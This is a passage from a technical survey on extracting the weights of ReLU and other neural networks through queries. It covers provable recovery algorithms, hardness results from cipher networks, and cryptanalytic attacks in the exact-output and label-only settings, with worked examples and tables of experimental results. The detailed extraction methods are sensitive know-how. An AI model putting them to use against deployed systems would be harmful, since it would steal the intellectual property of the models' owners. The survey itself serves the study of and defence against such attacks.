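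This saving largely survives errors in the answers. In *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) give an algorithm that works even when an adversary corrupts some of the outputs. Its squared error is at most a constant factor times that of the best-fitting ReLU, plus a small ε. It uses at most d + 1/p queries, up to logarithmic factors, which they prove is nearly optimal. However, the attacker must be able to query any point. An attacker who can only choose from a polynomial-sized pool of random inputs needs d/p labels, up to logarithmic factors, even if all the labels are correct. This would be a serious handicap for someone limited to genuine photographs or medical records.

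### Exact recovery with two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, aim for a functionally equivalent copy, but their method excludes some networks. The three layers include the output layer. For networks with one hidden layer, they allow any number of neurons, so there may be no direction that changes only one neuron. They therefore guess which side of each boundary is active. Since max(0, s) = s + max(0, −s), a wrong guess leaves only an affine error.

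In the example, a wrong guess about the neuron with weights (1, −1) gives

max(0, 2x₁ + 6x₂) − max(0, −5x₁ + 5x₂ − 5).

This differs from f by −5x₁ + 5x₂ − 5 at every input, and three more queries are enough to find that difference. For a network with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, the main term in the query count is a constant multiple of 784 × 128 (about 100,000), which is roughly the number of weights.

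With two hidden layers, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Find the critical points along a coordinate axis, and calculate the boundary through each one.
2. Discard the boundaries that belong to the second layer. A first-layer boundary is flat everywhere, but a second-layer boundary can bend where it crosses a first-layer one. The attacker therefore follows each flat boundary across the others and checks whether the slope still changes there.
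3. Work out which side of each first-layer boundary is active, by taking steps that change only one first-layer neuron.
4. Query the second layer directly. An attacker who knows the first layer can calculate an input that produces any desired non-negative outputs from it. The rest of the network then has only one hidden layer.

To see the bend in step 2, suppose the first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). When x₁ and x₂ are positive, the neuron's boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. When x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the boundary is x₁ = 1. The point (2, −1) also satisfies x₁ + x₂ = 1, but the slope of the neuron's output does not change there, so that line can't be a first-layer boundary.

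The same network shows how the method can fail. The point (0.2, 0) is on the boundary of h₂, but the second-layer neuron is inactive nearby, so the output stays at zero and queries near that point can't detect the boundary.

Daniely and Granot rule out such failures with the following conditions.

- Along each coordinate axis, the critical points are well separated, not too close to the origin and not too far from it. No two stretches between them have the same formula.
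- Each boundary belongs to one neuron. No two boundaries are parallel, and none is parallel to a coordinate axis.
- Each flat piece of a second-layer boundary corresponds to a single on/off pattern of the first layer.
- The top part of the network, considered separately, also meets the conditions above.
- The first layer has at most d neurons, and their weight vectors are linearly independent.
- Any small change in one first-layer output changes the final output.

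The last two conditions apply only to networks with two hidden layers. The other conditions fail only for a set of weights of measure zero, and adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to every weight, where d is the number of inputs, makes them hold with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵈ. The algorithm still runs in polynomial time after this change, but only if the attacker can read enough digits. With 784 inputs, each weight changes by at most about 10⁻²³⁶.

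The condition on the final output is more restrictive. Daniely and Granot show that it holds for most choices of weights if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first. For example, a network with 784 inputs and layers of 200 and 700 neurons meets this width requirement. The guarantee does not cover the many networks that get narrower towards the output.

### Why the hard networks are not counterexamples

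The lattice and cipher networks violate most of these conditions. Every neuron in their first layer reads a single coordinate, so its boundary is parallel to all the other axes. Each coordinate also has at least four parallel boundaries, at the edges of the ramps in its soft-sign and penalty functions. The first layer therefore has at least 4d neurons, too many for their weight vectors to be independent. Both kinds of network also have regions where the output is constantly zero. In a cipher network, the penalty on a coordinate axis is large enough to keep the output at zero, because every other coordinate is zero there, so step 1 would find nothing.

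The results would be compatible even without these violations, because the hardness of the lattice networks applies only to random examples, and the cipher networks have too many layers for Daniely and Granot's theorem to cover.

Slightly changing the weights could also affect Chen and colleagues' hardness proof for cipher networks, which requires calculating the network's exact outputs from those of a PRF. After the change, this calculation is only approximately right, and the digits beyond that approximation may depend on the key. An algorithm that recovered all deep networks except a set of measure zero would therefore not contradict the theorem. But at ordinary precision a change of 10⁻²³⁶ would almost never be visible in the outputs, so an algorithm that relied on it would not work on a real cipher network.

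### Convex networks with several layers

Depth alone does not prevent provable recovery. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed even power k ≥ 4 instead of applying a ReLU. The networks have no biases, each layer is narrower than the one before, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Such a network computes a convex function f.

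The method uses the symmetry of even powers. Write u = Wᵀx for the inputs to the first-layer neurons. Changing the sign of any coordinate of u leaves f unchanged. The attacker samples points uniformly from the region where f(x) ≤ 1, which is practical because the region is convex. By symmetry, different coordinates of u are uncorrelated over this region, as are the derivatives of f with respect to them. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the region and G the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ. If W is square and invertible, then

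GC = W D W⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix D. The columns of W are therefore eigenvectors of GC, a matrix that the attacker can estimate. If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, the attacker first finds the subspace on which f depends. After recovering a layer, the attacker can invert it and query the next one, much as Daniely and Granot do.

The proof also requires that the weight matrices be well conditioned and the eigenvalues well separated. For a network with L layers of weights, the number of queries grows as d^(L² + O(L)), whereas fitting f as a general polynomial would take about d^(k^(L−1)). With k = 4 and L = 4, that polynomial has degree 64. The new bound is polynomial in d for any fixed depth, but it is still very large, since the factor d^(L²) alone is 10¹⁸ when d = 100 and L = 3. The result does not extend to cipher networks, because non-negative weights rule out the subtractions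 that ReLU networks use to build threshold gates.

### The gap in depth

For ReLU networks of polynomial size, the theorems about value queries leave a gap between one hidden layer and six.

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient approximate recovery for all weights |
| 2 | Efficient exact recovery under the conditions above; the general case is open |
| 3 to 5 | No efficient algorithm with a proof, and no proof of hardness |
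| 6 or more | Some networks are hard to copy, if DDH holds |

Practical attacks work on deeper networks, but they rely partly on heuristics. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm proven to work for networks of any depth, even when no network fits the answers exactly. It needs polynomially many queries, but its running time is exponential in the size of the network. The exponential running time is consistent with the hardness theorem, since cipher networks get larger as the number of inputs grows.

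The gap is closely tied to whether three-layer threshold circuits can compute a PRF, a question circuit theorists have been trying to settle since the 1990s. If such circuits can, some networks with five hidden layers are hard to copy, because the lift adds two layers. An efficient algorithm for copying every network with five hidden layers would therefore prove that they cannot.

There may be other ways to narrow the gap from above. Chen and colleagues have a lift that adds one layer instead of two, but it works only for functions of a special form, which PRFs need not have. Another possibility is to start from a weak PRF, which has to look random only on random inputs. Qian's lattice function is one, and a network with two hidden layers can compute it. Qian cites a general method by Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026) for turning weak PRFs into ones that look random even on chosen inputs.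 They used it to build PRFs from circuits of logarithmic depth, where a few extra layers make no difference. A method that added only one layer to Qian's function would give hard networks with five hidden layers.

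## Deep ReLU networks with exact outputs

Provably efficient recovery is known only for networks with up to two hidden layers, but attackers have extracted most of the weights of networks with eight. Like Daniely and Granot's algorithm, their attacks recover a layer and then query the next one, but they rely on statistical tests instead of provable guarantees. Carlini and colleagues began this line of work by treating a network as an unusual block cipher. A network's layers process data in sequence, like the rounds of a cipher such as AES, but the secret is the affine maps themselves rather than a key used with public mixing operations.

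### Why small changes pass through a network

In differential cryptanalysis, a standard way to attack ciphers, the analyst chooses the difference between two messages and tries to predict what it will be after several rounds. In AES, the smallest possible change is one flipped bit. What the S-box does to a difference depends on data the analyst can't see, and a given nonzero input difference leads to any particular output difference for at most 4 of the 256 possible bytes. Over four rounds, a difference passes through at least 25 S-boxes, so the analyst predicts its whole path correctly with probability at most (4/256)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

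A ReLU network has no smallest change. Near almost every input, each neuron either passes on its pre-activation or outputs zero, and a small enough step δ doesn't switch any of them. With two hidden layers,

f(x + δ) − f(x) = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀δ,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The difference passes through every layer with certainty. At a critical point, a single diagonal entry switches between 0 and 1. Comparing the slopes on either side isolates that neuron, and all the layers after it contribute only a constant factor. An attacker can therefore recover the first layer without knowing anything about the others. The unprotected AES networks described earlier reveal their keys for a similar reason, because they accept inputs slightly above or below 0.

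In other respects extraction is harder than cryptanalysis. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers consider a cipher broken if they can distinguish it from a random function, while an extraction attack has to recover the parameters. Extraction attacks also have to deal with rounding errors, which cryptanalysts avoid because ciphers use exact arithmetic on finite sets.

### Recovering weights up to scale

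Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can query any real-valued input, and sees the raw output in 64-bit precision. The attacker finds critical points along random lines, as with one hidden layer, and calculates a second difference at each one:

f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) = ε c |⟨a, Δ′⟩|.

Here Δ is a direction in input space, Δ′ is the resulting direction in the outputs of the previous layer, a is the neuron's incoming weights, and c is the constant factor from the later layers. All affine terms on the left cancel, and the neuron contributes an absolute value because max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|.

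Suppose a network has four inputs and the attacker already knows that its first layer computes hᵢ = max(0, xᵢ). A second-layer neuron computes

max(0, h₁ + 3h₂ − 2h₃ + 4h₄ − 5).

Two of its critical points are A = (4, 1, 1, −1) and B = (−1, 1, 1, 1). Different later neurons are active at the two points, so c can differ between them. In this example, c is 10 at A and −2 at B. Dividing the second differences by ε gives these values.

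| Direction | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 0 |
| x₂ | 30 | −6 |
| x₃ | 20 | −4 |
| x₄ | 0 | −8 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 40 | −6 |
| x₂ and x₃ together | 10 | −2 |
| x₂ and x₄ together | 30 | −14 |

At A, the combined value for x₁ and x₂ is 10 + 30, so those two weights have the same sign. The value for x₂ and x₃ is 30 − 20, so their signs differ. The first three weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2, and the fourth is unknown because h₄ is inactive at A. At B, the first weight is unknown and the others are in the ratio 3 : −2 : 4. The two partial signatures agree on the entries they share, which suggests that they come from the same neuron, and together they give (1, 3, −2, 4). At A, this vector's inner product with h is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, so the bias is −5.

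In a real network, an attacker usually can't change one hidden output at a time, so the attacker steps in many random directions, calculates how each step changes the previous layer's outputs, and solves a system of linear equations for the weights. If some weights are still missing after merging, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary to places where other neurons in the previous layer are active.

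The random lines cross boundaries from every layer, and the layer of a given critical point is not known in advance. Carlini and colleagues treat every point as if it belonged to the layer they are working on. Points from the same neuron in that layer produce matching signatures. The researchers expected points from deeper layers to produce vectors that match no others, which they could discard. If all neurons turn up equally often, finding each of a network's N neurons at least twice takes somewhat more than N log N critical points, or about 16,000 for 2,048 neurons.

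Rounding errors make deeper layers harder to extract. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent them from recovering the third. They therefore refine each layer before extracting the next. For each neuron, they collect at least as many critical points as it has incoming weights, then solve for the weights again by requiring the pre-activation to be zero at each point. This reduces the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

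### Finding the signs

A signature leaves two candidates for each neuron. In the example, (1, 3, −2, 4) with bias −5 and (−1, −3, 2, −4) with bias 5 have the same critical points but are active on opposite sides of them. If the attacker gets a single sign wrong, they miscalculate the next layer's inputs and usually fail to recover that layer.

If the layers shrink quickly enough, the attacker can find the signs as in a network with one hidden layer, by changing the input in a way that affects only one neuron. In most networks, no such change exists. Suppose every layer has 256 neurons and about half are inactive at a given input. The attacker can then move the next layer's inputs in only about 128 independent directions, too few to control its 256 neurons separately.

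For these networks, Carlini and colleagues guess the signs of a whole layer at once. To test a guess, they take critical points of one neuron in the next layer and calculate the neuron's inputs there. These inputs all satisfy a single linear equation if the guess is right, and almost certainly don't if it is wrong. They can test every guess with the same critical points, so the number of queries grows only linearly. The running time is exponential because a layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ sign combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 10⁷⁷ for 256.

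Carlini and colleagues ran the complete attack on six small networks, each with a single output.

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Queries | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 32 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 | 128 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

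The copies are nearly exact, but the only large networks copied have one hidden layer. The largest has about 100,000 weights, and the attack on it took less than an hour.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with three faster methods. The main one, the neuron wiggle, takes two equal small steps from a critical point, one in the direction that affects the target neuron most and one in the opposite direction. If the target neuron contributes t to the change in output when it is active, and the other neurons contribute n, the output changes by t + n on the active side and by −n on the inactive side. The attacker guesses that the side with the larger change is the active one.

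| t | n | Change on active side | Change on inactive side | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | Right |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | Wrong |

The guess is wrong only if n has the opposite sign to t and is more than half the size of t. Both values vary between critical points because different later neurons are active. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the test at 200 critical points per neuron and take a majority vote.

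A rough calculation shows why this should work in wide layers. In a layer of 256 neurons, the step changes each of the other neurons by about 1/√256 = 1/16 as much as it changes the target. If 128 of them are active and affect the output equally strongly but with random signs, n is typically about √128/16 ≈ 0.7 times the size of t. A single guess is then right about 76% of the time, and the majority vote of 200 independent guesses is practically never wrong.

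The other two methods solve linear equations. The first works when the attacker can move a layer's inputs in enough independent directions, which is usually possible only near the start of the network. It solves for each neuron's effect on the output, and any neuron with zero effect is inactive. It needs only d + 1 queries for a layer of d neurons. The second works on the last hidden layer, where each neuron's effect on the output is the same for every input, so the attacker can combine equations from unrelated inputs.

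Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Finding the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They assumed that the attacker already had every signature, so the test did not extract the whole network.

### Networks trained on standard benchmarks

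In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined the two attacks in one program and found that assuming the signatures were already known had left out most of the computation. In their larger models, finding signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time. They extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes for previous methods.

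Foerster and colleagues also found that earlier tests had been too easy. Carlini and colleagues had trained their deeper networks on random data, and such networks were much faster to extract than ones trained on MNIST. On the MNIST networks, refining the weights took up to 33 times as long as recovering the signatures, so Foerster and colleagues left refinement out of their timings.

The majority vote is less reliable than the rough calculation suggests. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected more critical points to correct any wrong signs, but Foerster and colleagues found that the number of correct signs often stopped rising after about 25 points. Some neurons have weight vectors close to those of their neighbours, so any step that affects one affects the others too. When Foerster and colleagues moved such a neuron even closer to its neighbours, the vote gave the wrong sign with high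 confidence, an error that extra votes cannot correct if each is more likely to be wrong than right.

On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they gave their attack the true weights of the first three layers. It had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer when they stopped it after 36 hours. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traced failures of this kind to two errors in the original method.

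The first concerns the linear equations for a signature. Suppose an input activates three neurons in the first layer and five in the second. The attacker can move the second layer's outputs in at most three independent directions, which gives three equations for five unknown weights in a third-layer neuron. The original attack accepts one of the infinitely many solutions, usually a wrong one. In the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution. Liu and colleagues instead keep the whole family of solutions for each critical point and look for a solution common to two families, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

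The second error was to assume that critical points from deeper layers never produce matching signatures. If two critical points of a deeper neuron have the same neurons active in all the layers in between, those layers act as the same matrix at both points, so the signatures match and the attacker mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the current layer. To detect these cases, Liu and colleagues use the layers recovered so far to predict about 100 places on each boundary, then query the network to check whether the boundary passes through them. A boundary that has bent somewhere unexpected belongs to a deeper neuron. They also discard groups of matching points that are small or contain many points that fail this test.

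They recover the signs by combining the linear equations with the neuron wiggle. They accept the wiggle's result only for the neurons with the clearest votes, which leaves few enough unknowns for the equations to determine the rest. In their tests on the large CIFAR-10 network, the combined method made no sign errors, compared with 15 for the wiggle alone. As in the original experiment, the attacker already had the signatures.

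Liu and colleagues then ran the complete attack on three narrow networks with eight hidden layers.

| Training data | Neurons per hidden layer | Queries | Time | Inputs covered | Relative error on about that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 930 million | 19.5 hours | 73% | at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MNIST | 8 | 300 million | 1.8 hours | 75% | at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MNIST | 16 | – | – | Stopped at layer 7 | – |

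An input counts as covered if the attack recovered every weight that affects the output for that input. Counting weights alone would have been misleading, because 93% of the weights in the smaller MNIST network are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect that network's output, but the few it missed in deeper layers affect a quarter of inputs.

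Some of these gaps will not close with more queries. If a neuron in one layer is inactive at every critical point of a neuron in the next, those points give no information about the weight connecting the two neurons, even if both are active elsewhere. One such weight in the smaller MNIST network matters on 11% of inputs. In a test that supplied the true earlier layers, doubling the number of critical points raised this network's coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%.

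The coverage figures also come from unusual inputs. Liu and colleagues drew them from a box where every coordinate runs from −1,000 to 1,000, so that nearly all the neurons would switch somewhere in it. Images of digits occupy a tiny part of that box, and the copy could be better or worse on them.

Numerical error stopped the attack on the network with 16 neurons per layer. In the seventh layer, the attack recovered the signatures of only 12 neurons, and not precisely enough to find their signs. When Liu and colleagues supplied the true weights of all earlier layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in each of the deeper layers. The attack therefore failed because small errors built up from one layer to the next.

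Width makes matching critical points more reliable. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, only 3 of the 189 groups of more than two matching points came from the wrong layer. But comparing critical points becomes very slow at that width, and nobody in this line of work has yet run the complete attack on a network that is both wide and deep.

### Several outputs and other activations

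Classifiers usually return one output for each class, but most of these attacks use only one output at a time. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses all of them. Crossing a critical point changes the slopes of every output by a multiple of the same signature. With two outputs, the changes might be (10, 30, −20) and (−5, −15, 10), both multiples of (1, 3, −2). Combining the changes reduces the effect of rounding and requires no extra queries. In experiments, the gain was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to practical use than the 64-bit arithmetic that earlier attacks assumed. The multipliers, here 10 and −5, also reveal some information about later layers, but Abad and colleagues say this does not directly strengthen complete attacks.

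In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extend these attacks to parametric ReLU (PReLU), which turns a negative pre-activation t into st instead of zero, with the slope s set by training. They show that older methods for recovering a neuron's sign fail on PReLU because those methods need the inactive side to output zero. However, the neuron's effect on the network's output is s times as large on the negative side, so if s is between 0 and 1, comparing the two sides reveals both the slope and the sign. They ran complete attacks on several PReLU networks, including ones trained on MNIST, on a single processor core.

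They also found that recovering weights from second differences fails on highly expansive networks, for both ReLU and PReLU. A network is expansive if some layer has more neurons than inputs. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all interesting networks are expansive, so the amount of expansion an attack can handle is an important practical limit.

Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise linearity the one assumption their attack could not drop, because smooth activations have no critical points. However, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack that recovers weights and biases for a broad class of activations, including the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU, so a smooth activation is not a defence in itself. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues,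 2026) and *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extend the approach to convolutional and recurrent networks, respectively.

An attacker who recovers only some of the weights could try to learn the rest by training. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) keep the recovered weights fixed and train the others to match the victim's predicted labels. On their two smallest artificial networks, the copies agreed with the victim on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was 56% and 58%, somewhat better than training a copy from scratch. However, the extraction stage used the victim's gradients, hidden activations and true weights, which a real attacker would not have. Biswas and colleagues also stress that two networks can agree on labels without having similar weights.

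### What "polynomial time" means here

Canales-Martínez et al. and Liu et al. both describe their attacks as polynomial-time. Each algebraic step takes polynomial time once the attacker has suitable critical points and exact numbers, but the evidence that the attacker can get these varies.

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| No two neurons in a layer have parallel weight vectors | Proved for random real weights, with probability 1. Nearly parallel vectors do occur and cause wrong signs. |
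| A polynomial number of random lines finds every neuron's boundary | Measured for most neurons in the networks tested, but false for some networks. |
| Every weight that matters has an effect near some critical point of its neuron | Measured, and false for a few weights in two of Liu and colleagues' three networks. |
| The equations from different critical points determine each signature | Measured in narrow networks. The method fails on highly expansive ones. |
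| Votes on a neuron's sign are right more often than wrong | Measured, and false for some neurons. The combined method needs it only for the clearest votes. |
| The number of digits needed grows only polynomially | Hoped for. In practice, 64-bit numbers were not enough for eight layers of 16 neurons. |

Canales-Martínez and colleagues compare their attack to most attacks on ciphers, which are heuristics that can fail in unlucky cases. They say only that they expect the required precision to grow polynomially. They also mention neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, which a limited search may miss.

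No proof could establish the second assumption for all networks, because the bump described in the previous section can be exponentially narrow. Measured query counts give some idea of how the attacks scale on ordinary networks, but they cover only a small range. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per weight on their largest network with one hidden layer, while Liu and colleagues used about 44,000 per parameter on the smaller MNIST network with eight hidden layers.

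The cipher networks also show that these assumptions cannot all hold for every deep network, unless DDH is false. The penalty hides the boundaries of every neuron that depends on the key, so the attack has no critical points for calculating those neurons' signatures.

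## Deep ReLU networks that return only a label

A service that returns only the predicted class hides the slopes that exact-output attacks measure. If the network returns "dog" for two neighbouring inputs, the attacker can't tell whether a neuron switched on or off between them. The attacker can detect only changes of label. A binary search between an input labelled "dog" and one labelled "cat" leads to a point on the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal.

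An attacker also cannot recover the exact logits from labels, however many queries it makes. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same function to each of them, changes no label. The attacker can therefore aim only for a copy that gives the same label on every input.

Yi Chen and five co-authors published the first cryptanalytic attack under these conditions in 2024. It needed polynomially many queries but exponential time, because it tried every combination of signs in a layer. It worked only on binary classifiers, and the largest network they extracted had four hidden neurons.

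### Bends in the decision boundary

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) replaced the exponential search with a method based on the shape of the decision boundary. The decision boundary is flat where no neuron switches, because the scores are affine there. It bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary, because that neuron starts or stops contributing to the scores. The paper calls a point on such a bend a dual point, because it lies on both boundaries. A dual point is a critical point that the attacker can find from labels alone.

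For example, suppose a network with two inputs answers "dog" when

g(x) = |x₁ − 2| − 2 + ½ max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

is positive and "cat" otherwise. (The absolute value takes two ReLUs.) The "cat" region is a vertical strip with a pointed top. Its left edge follows the line x₁ = 0 up to (0, 2) and then leans right. Its right edge follows x₁ = 4 up to (4, 0) and then leans left, and the edges meet at (2, 3). The bends at (0, 2) and (4, 0) both lie on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, so joining them gives the third neuron's weights in the ratio 1 : 2.

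If a network takes only two inputs, the attacker cannot tell which bends come from the same neuron, since a line passes through any two points. With three inputs, each bend is a line. Two lines from the same neuron lie in a common plane, which two unrelated lines almost never do. In general, a dual point reveals d − 2 of the d − 1 independent directions in a first-layer neuron's boundary, and a second dual point on the same neuron supplies the missing one. To find these directions, the attacker measures the orientation of the decision boundary on each side of the bend, using about one binary search per input coordinate.

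For deeper layers, the attacker maps the dual points through the layers already recovered and merges partial signatures, as in the exact-output attacks.

The attacker must still find each neuron's sign. An attacker with exact outputs can compare how much the output changes on the two sides of the neuron's boundary. Carlini and colleagues instead follow the decision boundary in both directions and compare the distances to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the active side, the neuron adds to the changes that later neurons receive, so one of them usually switches sooner. In the third layer of their test network, later neurons changed faster on the active side at 82% of dual points on average, but at only 59% for the least reliable neuron. If each comparison is correct 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 1,000 dual points to be 99% reliable.

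The test network, trained on CIFAR-10, had four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Carlini and colleagues report that they recovered every sign, and nearly all the weights to 18 or more bits of precision, in about a day on a 256-core machine. This was not a black-box attack, because they supplied each stage with the true weights of the earlier layers and calculated slopes from the network's own weights instead of from labels. They also left out the time for matching dual points to neurons, which would have taken weeks and required comparing about a million points in pairs. The experiment shows that the individual steps work when their inputs are accurate.

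A later version of the paper adds a complete attack that uses only labels, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that this network is untrained. Its designers gave it orthogonal weights and adjusted the biases so that every neuron is active on about half of the sampled inputs.

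### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with polynomially many queries. In their earlier paper, Ito and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in deep networks. An attacker can locate a neuron's boundary only by trying inputs on both sides of it. Ito and colleagues call a neuron persistent if it is inactive with probability at most ε, and dead if it is active with probability at most ε. When ε is well below 1/N, an attacker with N queries will probably never see such a neuron switch.

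They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes, with average accuracies of 94.7% and 84.8%. They then fed in random Gaussian inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. In each layer, they picked out the neuron least often active and the one least often inactive. The probability that the first was active and the probability that the second was inactive both fell exponentially with depth, in trained and untrained networks. In the deeper layers, some neurons never switched in the sample.

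A rough calculation for a wide, untrained network without biases shows why. If two vectors have cosine similarity c, a layer of random ReLU neurons turns them into vectors with similarity of about

(√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) / π,

which is always larger than c unless c is already 1. (The random networks of sign neurons that Das and colleagues studied do the opposite and push inputs apart.) Two Gaussian inputs start out nearly orthogonal, but deep in the network they look much the same. Each neuron's pre-activation then consists of a large part common to all inputs and a small part that varies, in a typical ratio of √c to √(1 − c). The largest common part among 256 neurons is about 2.8 times the typical size, which gives the following estimates.

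| Layer | Similarity of the vectors it receives | Chance that its most one-sided neuron is in its rarer state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 1 in 400 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1 in 200 billion |

Dual points become rare at the same rate. If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its boundary with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about two in a billion for a neuron that is inactive on one input in a billion. Ito and colleagues explored a million dual points in their networks and found that each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p).

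The exponential growth was measured over 20 layers with Gaussian inputs and is not a proven result. Other inputs might switch a particular neuron more often, but an attacker who doesn't know the neuron's weights can't aim for its boundary. Shallower networks may not have the problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported no persistent neurons in their CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers.

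### What one missing neuron does to the next layer

An attacker can safely ignore a dead neuron, because it contributes nothing. A persistent neuron contributes to the next layer on practically every input. Suppose a layer receives u₁ and u₂ and computes

h₁ = max(0, u₁), h₂ = max(0, u₂), p = max(0, u₁ − u₂ + 100),

and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ + p − 105). If p is active on every input the attacker tries, the next neuron's boundary is h₁ + 2h₂ + u₁ − u₂ = 5. Its form depends on which of the other two neurons are active.

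| Region | Boundary |
|---|---|
| u₁ > 0, u₂ > 0 | 2u₁ + u₂ = 5 |
| u₁ > 0, u₂ < 0 | 2u₁ − u₂ = 5 |
| u₁ < 0, u₂ > 0 | u₁ + u₂ = 5 |

An attacker who has never seen p switch treats it as dead and looks for weights on h₁ and h₂ alone. From the first row, the attacker infers a ratio of 2 : 1, but the true ratio is 1 : 2. In the second row, the boundary depends on u₂, which the attacker cannot explain because h₂ is zero there. No pair of weights fits all three rows, so the attacker settles on a compromise that is wrong everywhere.

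Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle between the estimated weight vector and the true one. According to the equations in their proof, the bound is proportional to the next neuron's weight on the missing neuron, so it is zero when the missing neuron doesn't matter and usually positive otherwise. To measure the error, they left one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more dual points reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off at about the value the bound predicts.

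The error is smaller in wider networks because each neuron has a smaller share of the total weight. Ito and colleagues measured it as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Their fitted trends imply that going from 16 to 256 neurons per layer reduces the error by a factor of about 22 on MNIST and 66 on Fashion-MNIST. But an attacker can't choose the victim network's width, and the error carries over into every later layer.

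### Recovering a persistent neuron from the layer above

Ito and colleagues' remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a ReLU that is always active does nothing. The persistent neuron is then an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, and the attacker can look for its weights in the next layer's boundaries. In the example, this means fitting an equation that involves both layers at once:

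a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ = 5.

The second row of the table gives b₂ = −1 and a₁ + b₁ = 2. The third gives b₁ = 1 and a₂ + b₂ = 1. So a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, which are the correct weights on h₁ and h₂. The weight vector of the persistent neuron is (b₁, b₂) = (1, −1). These values also satisfy the first row.

The attacker never learns the 100 in p, because it merges with the next neuron's bias. The copy uses u₁ − u₂ without a ReLU, which makes no difference unless u₂ exceeds u₁ by more than 100. For example, at u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 150, the real p is zero and the next neuron's pre-activation is 195, but the copy computes 145.

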